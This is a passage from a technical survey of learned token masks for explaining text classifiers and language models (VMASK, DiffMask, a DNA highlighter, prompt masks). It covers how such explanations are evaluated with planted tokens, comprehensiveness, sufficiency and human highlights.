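After training, the classifier multiplies each word's embedding by the word's keep probability instead of drawing a mask. A keep probability of 0.5 therefore halves the embedding, although training mostly used multipliers close to 0 or 1. Dropout, a common technique, similarly removes random parts of a network during training and uses averages afterwards.

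VMASK gives each word type a single value for the whole task. "Good" gets the same value in "good" and "not good", so the mask can't show which words mattered in a particular sentence. To find that out, a user has to apply another explanation method to the trained classifier.

It also changes the model being explained. Chen and Ji intend this because they want a classifier that relies on fewer, clearer words. But a company that wants to know why its current classifier rejected a complaint would learn only about a new classifier, which may use different words even when it gives the same label.

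### The highlighter and classifiers that average

Berman and colleagues train a separate network, the Explainer, to highlight the relevant parts of a model's input, and leave the model itself unchanged. They adapted an image method to token sequences and tested it on DNA, where each token is a group of six bases and the model predicts the organism's superkingdom, phylum and genus. They expect the method to extend to ordinary text, but have not tested it there.

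The Explainer is a recurrent network that outputs one mask for every class. For each token, the final mask $m$ takes the highest value among the masks for the correct classes. Training adds four terms with equal weight:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Classification | A wrong prediction when only the selected tokens remain |
| Entropy | A confident prediction when only the other tokens remain |
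| Area | High average mask values, and an area outside a set minimum and maximum |
| Smoothness | Jumps between neighbouring mask values |

A mask of all ones would satisfy the first two terms, so only the area term stops the Explainer from highlighting everything. The classification term uses the correct labels, not the model's predictions. When the model is wrong, the Explainer therefore learns to highlight evidence for the correct label, which does not explain the mistake. Training on the model's predictions would fix this.

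For the entropy term to work, a completely masked sequence has to give roughly equal probabilities for all classes. This failed for the DNA model, which averages the final states of all tokens before it classifies the sequence. A token with a zero embedding still produces a final state, partly because attention copies information from its neighbours, and that state enters the average. Berman and colleagues therefore apply the mask twice, once to the embeddings and again to the final states $h_i$ just before averaging:

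$$\bar h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i\,h_i$$

Classifiers that use only the classification token don't need the second mask, because the final states of the other tokens never reach the classification step directly.

If the average still divides by all $n$ tokens, as in this formula, the second mask lowers the model's confidence when it keeps few tokens, whichever ones they are. Keeping a fifth of the tokens shrinks $\bar h$ to about a fifth of its length, even if those tokens contain all the evidence. In a two-class model whose score depends only on $\bar h$, a score of 4 would fall to 0.8 and the probability from 0.98 to 0.69. Dividing by the sum of the mask values would prevent this, but would need a special rule for a fully masked text.

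### Masks over prompts

Large language models produce text instead of a class, so learning a prompt mask first requires a measurable output, such as the next-token probabilities. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, adapted DiffMask to find the words in a question that most affect the model's uncertainty. They then replaced the top three with synonyms and checked whether the answers differed. Differing answers may indicate an ambiguous question, such as "When did the team win the championship?"

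Their mask $q$ runs the other way, with 1 for a fully masked token. It maximises

$$\big|H(p(\cdot\mid x_q))-H(p(\cdot\mid x))\big|-\lambda\lVert q\rVert_1$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. With $\lambda=0.5$, masking a token completely is worthwhile only if it changes the entropy by more than 0.5. The fit takes 30 steps per prompt.

This deletion objective is unusual because it targets the entropy of the model's probabilities. If masking a word changes them from 90% "Paris" and 10% "Rome" to the reverse, the entropy stays the same and the word gets no credit. This suits Chen and colleagues, who want to detect uncertainty, but the mask doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. To do that, it would need to preserve or lower the probability of that answer. The method also lacks DiffMask's shared voting networks, which protect against hindsight.

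Other recent methods for text don't learn a mask. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) keeps, drops or swaps words in many copies of a prompt and compares the outputs, which works even for online services that don't provide gradients. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps left by masked words with fluent text, so the model being explained receives ordinary sentences. However, the new words can themselves affect the prediction, as "very" would if it replaced "not".

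*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for masking a language model's internal parts without fixing a sparsity level. Each training step draws a random number of parts to keep and updates one ranking of the parts that has to work for any number kept. The other parts receive the values they would have had for a different, real prompt. This kind of replacement could also help with token masks. To test "good" in the example review, an analyst could swap in "bad" from a matching review, without needing a neutral vector or a partly masked word.

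## Testing token masks

Nobody knows for certain which words a classifier relied on in a real text, so in 2020 De Cao and colleagues first tested DiffMask on their digit-counting model, which is simple enough for them to work out which inputs it must use.

### Counting digits

The model's input is a list of up to ten digits and two query digits, such as 8 and 1. The task is to determine whether the first query digit appears more often in the list than the second. The first layer combines each list digit with the query and converts it into two numbers, processing each list digit separately. A recurrent layer then processes these pairs in order and outputs the answer.

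The first layer can't count, because it sees only one digit of the list at a time. Its outputs for 8s and 1s are clearly separate from those for other digits, so it acts as a filter, and the recurrent layer must do the counting. The answer key therefore divides the importance equally among all the 8s and 1s and gives the other digits none.

De Cao and colleagues compared each method's scores for the first layer's outputs with this key. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 0.69 for no overlap.

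| Method | Divergence from the key |
|---|---|
| DiffMask | 0.00 |
| *Restricting the Flow*, which fits noise to each input | 0.18 |
| Guan and colleagues' method, which also fits noise to each input | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |

Exact erasure searches for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer, and here that set always contains one digit. Marking one digit gives a divergence of 0.22 if the list contains two relevant digits and 0.32 if it contains three, so an average of 0.27 is unsurprising.

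DiffMask's perfect score shows that sharing a network across inputs can prevent hindsight bias, but the task suits DiffMask unusually well. Its voting network receives one digit's state at a time, without information about which digit is in the majority, so it has to keep every 8 and every 1 to preserve the answers across many lists. A mask that keeps a single 8 is still a correct preservation mask, but it doesn't match the key, which lists everything the model processes.

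Exact search also provides a known answer for testing masks fitted to one text at a time. De Cao and colleagues turned off the shared network and used gradient descent to fit masks to a small recurrent sentiment classifier, using short sentences of up to 25 words. The mask was a smallest sufficient set for only 33% of the sentences. With REINFORCE, an older technique that estimates gradients from random trials, the figure was 9%.

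BERT's design provides another check. Its sentiment classifier reads only the final state of the classification token, so a map of the last layer should always rank that state first. DiffMask ranked it first for 99% of the validation sentences, and *Restricting the Flow* did so for 71%.

### Planting a decisive token

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created known answers in real text by inserting new tokens that determine the label. They used three rules:

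- A single token gives the label.
- A token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- Two tokens give the label by their order.

They added such examples to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, making each training set 20% larger. They then confirmed that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts containing the planted tokens, the BERT classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time. The State task for time series lacks this kind of check.

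The comparison covered gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions on randomly masked copies of a text. It did not include learned masks. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, as a range over the nine combinations of dataset and rule.

| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 |
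| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 0.59–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as baseline | 0.47–0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector as baseline | 0.29–0.59 |

The simplest method did best, but only for BERT. Its precision was about 0.5 on all the two-token rules with a recurrent network. Results also depended heavily on the choice of replacement. For the single-token rule on long film reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.99 with the mask token, 0.59 with the zero vector and 0.28 with the padding token. A learned mask that uses padding could have a similar problem, although this test doesn't show that it would.

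If a planted token indicates a positive label and the review is already positive, the review's own words may be enough to preserve the prediction, so a preservation mask could correctly leave out the planted token. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the planted tokens always contradict the review's original label, with very similar results. That version suits masks better because the review's own words no longer support the prediction.

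### DiffMask and VMASK on real text

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall against the true labels, was 38.3% with 46% of the tokens masked and 37.9% on the full sentences. Importance scores were stable, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across five training runs.

But two sets of predictions can both have an F1 score of 38% and disagree on many sentences, so the unchanged score doesn't show that the individual predictions stayed the same. De Cao and colleagues also don't report what happens after masking a random 46% of the tokens.

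The question answering experiment used a 24-layer BERT model. Masks from its upper layers dropped more than 95% of the tokens, and the model still gave its original answer more than 90% of the time. Hindsight bias in the upper layers, described earlier, may have contributed to this result.

When the model answered wrongly, the masks still kept the correct answer's tokens about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the correct answer was still a candidate for the model. Alternatively, the masks may keep names and other nouns in general, since these make up 84% of the answers. Checking how often the masks keep other nouns in the same passages would help distinguish these explanations.

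Chen and Ji tested VMASK in 2020 on seven datasets with three classifiers: a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT. VMASK was more accurate than ordinary training in all 21 combinations, by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Some of the gains were tiny. On one set of 500 questions, VMASK raised BERT's accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0%, which is three more questions classified correctly.

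The VMASK paper measured interpretability by deleting the five words that LIME or Shapley value sampling ranked highest and recording how much the predicted class's probability fell. The fall was larger with VMASK than without it in 39 of 42 comparisons. The clearest case was BERT on short film reviews with LIME, where the fall grew from 35.9 to 46.9 percentage points.

This result shows that VMASK produces classifiers that depend more heavily on a few words, as Chen and Ji intended. It doesn't test the mask itself, because LIME and Shapley sampling chose the words.

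In another test, which did use the mask, they kept only the words with the highest mask values and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. For the convolutional and recurrent networks, two words reproduced about 80% of the predictions, even for film reviews averaging 268 words. Always guessing one class would match only about half of the predictions on those reviews. BERT needed more words, possibly because it makes more use of context.

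### The highlighter on DNA

Berman and colleagues published a larger test in 2026, using 103,638 DNA sequences. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after different kinds of masking, with each class weighted equally in the average.

| Input | Superkingdom (4 classes) | Phylum (55) | Genus (1,878) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Soft mask | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
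| Rounded mask | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Inverted rounded mask | 44.9% | 26.2% | 4.9% |

The soft mask preserves almost all of the accuracy, but it hides little. Its average value is 0.73, and 67% of its values are above 0.5. Accuracy drops sharply after rounding, so the classifier was still using tokens with low mask values. A user who looks only at the highlighted tokens would miss some of the tokens the classifier uses.

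The classifier does much better with the rounded mask than with its inverse, but the rounded mask also keeps about twice as many tokens. Comparing it with a random two thirds of each sequence would show how much of the difference comes from choosing the right tokens. Using only the third that the mask removes, the classifier still identifies the superkingdom 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

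Berman and colleagues also classified the highlighted and unhighlighted stretches as separate sequences, to check whether the blanks between them had affected the result. Accuracy for genus was 36.3% on the highlighted stretches and 9.6% on the unhighlighted ones, so the blanks don't explain the difference.

The highlighter has a clearer advantage over LIME in speed. Training took 15 hours and 40 minutes, and masking the whole test set took another 20 minutes. LIME needed 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three levels of classification, so the highlighter saves time after about 2,200 sequences even if a user needs only one level. Berman and colleagues compared the quality of the two methods only by inspecting an example.

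### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency work for text as they do for hospital records, with words in place of measurements. The artificial sentiment model described earlier assigns "The film is not good" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Removing "not" and "good" lowers the probability to 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. Keeping only these two words leaves it at 0.95, so sufficiency is 0, and lower sufficiency is better. Testers usually average each score over several fractions of the text, since the right number of words is unknown.

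In 2021, Hase and colleagues used these scores to compare explanation methods for BERT on six datasets. One method, Gradient Search, fits a mask to each text by gradient descent. Random search tries random selections of tokens and keeps the best one. Parallel local search starts from several random selections and keeps any change that improves the score. All methods had a limited number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per explanation. The table gives averages, in percentage points, over all the datasets except a set of short film reviews.

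| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Search | 2.5 | 30.9 | 21.6 |
| Random search | −5.6 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Parallel local search | −7.2 | 58.9 | 44.7 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 51.1 | 39.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.7 | 22.1 | 20.4 |

Gradient Search's learned mask did worse than random search on both scores in all five of these datasets. Random search has an advantage because it chooses selections by the same score that the test reports. But Gradient Search is also optimised to preserve the prediction, so its worse results suggest that the optimisation worked badly. This is consistent with DiffMask's low rate of optimal masks when fitted to single sentences.

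Hase and colleagues also argue that the scores themselves can mislead. Keeping 5% of a review's words produces an off-distribution input. For a given trained model, replacing the words did cause the prediction to change. Hase and colleagues therefore find it imprecise to object, as is common, that testers can't tell whether the prediction changed because evidence disappeared or because the input was strange.

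Their own objection, described earlier, is that a classifier's response to unfamiliar text depends largely on chance details of its training. This objection applies to the scores as much as to the explanations, since two classifiers trained on the same data could respond differently to the same masked review and so receive different scores.

### The cost of training on masked text

Their remedy was to train the classifier on masked copies of the texts as well as the full texts. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points but raised accuracy on randomly masked texts by up to 22.9 points.

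Comprehensiveness fell for most methods, with random search losing 14 points on average. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores, because strange text can more easily push a model to extreme confidence. This is plausible, but retraining also teaches a classifier to use whatever words remain, so it should lose less confidence when words are removed, even if unfamiliar inputs had never been a problem.

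The bigger problem is that the explanation then describes a different classifier, which may rely on different words even if it agrees with the original on nearly every full text.

Some models are trained to handle masked words. The diffusion language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, learned to treat its mask token as "no information at this position". Most language models generate text from left to right and have no such token, so replacing a word with a zero vector or padding gives them input they weren't trained on.

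### Agreement with human highlights

Many datasets include words or passages that people highlighted as reasons for a label. De Cao and colleagues chose not to judge DiffMask by such highlights, because people can't see what a model used. Agreement with the highlights measures plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to a person. Bastings and colleagues cite research on film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A person might highlight "dreadful acting" instead, so a mask that correctly marks the rating would get a lower score.

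Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, measured faithfulness and agreement with human highlights (AUPRC). The table shows their results for a classifier of film reviews and another that identifies the hypothesis discussed in biology abstracts. Their MaRC method fits a mask to each text.

| Method | Reviews, agreement | Reviews, comprehensiveness | Abstracts, agreement | Abstracts, comprehensiveness |
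|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.191 |
| MaRC | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.442 | 0.827 | 0.309 | 0.587 |
| Network trained on MaRC's masks | 0.565 | 0.652 | 0.431 | 0.503 |

On the abstracts, the words MaRC selects match people's choices better than those Shapley sampling selects, but removing them affects the classifier less. Shapley sampling has an advantage in the removal test because it also measures how predictions change as words appear.

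The network trained on MaRC's masks beat those masks on all four measures, although it never saw the human highlights. Brinner and Zarrieß think fitting a mask to one text picks up accidental features, which average out over many texts. The comparison is fair because both methods explain the same classifier, and the result supports the case for shared networks.

An earlier experiment shows that a mask can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. When Brinner and Zarrieß removed MaRC's smoothness term, its score for matching whole human-highlighted passages fell from 0.163 to 0.091, while comprehensiveness rose slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535. They had also chosen the method's settings by how coherent the highlighted text looked, which favours plausibility.

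### Little evidence on large language models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test learned token masks, and the recent comparisons of explanation methods on large language models omit them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares ways of finding important input tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, using factual questions, reading comprehension and film reviews. Its baselines use gradients, attention or a decomposition of the model's internal states. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) tests explanations by hiding up to 20% of the tokens from the model's attention, which keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions. Researchers could use the same test to evaluate learned masks.

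Masks over a language model's internal parts have stronger results, although the measures used don't test which words in a prompt mattered. Arora and colleagues' method ranks first on a public benchmark for finding the parts responsible for a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score measures how strongly the model prefers the right next word over an alternative when only the selected parts work normally. Matching the full model's preference, however many parts were selected, would give a score of about 1, so 5.6 means that the selected parts exaggerate the preference instead of reproducing it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit, and add a measure that checks only whether the model prefers the right word to the alternative.
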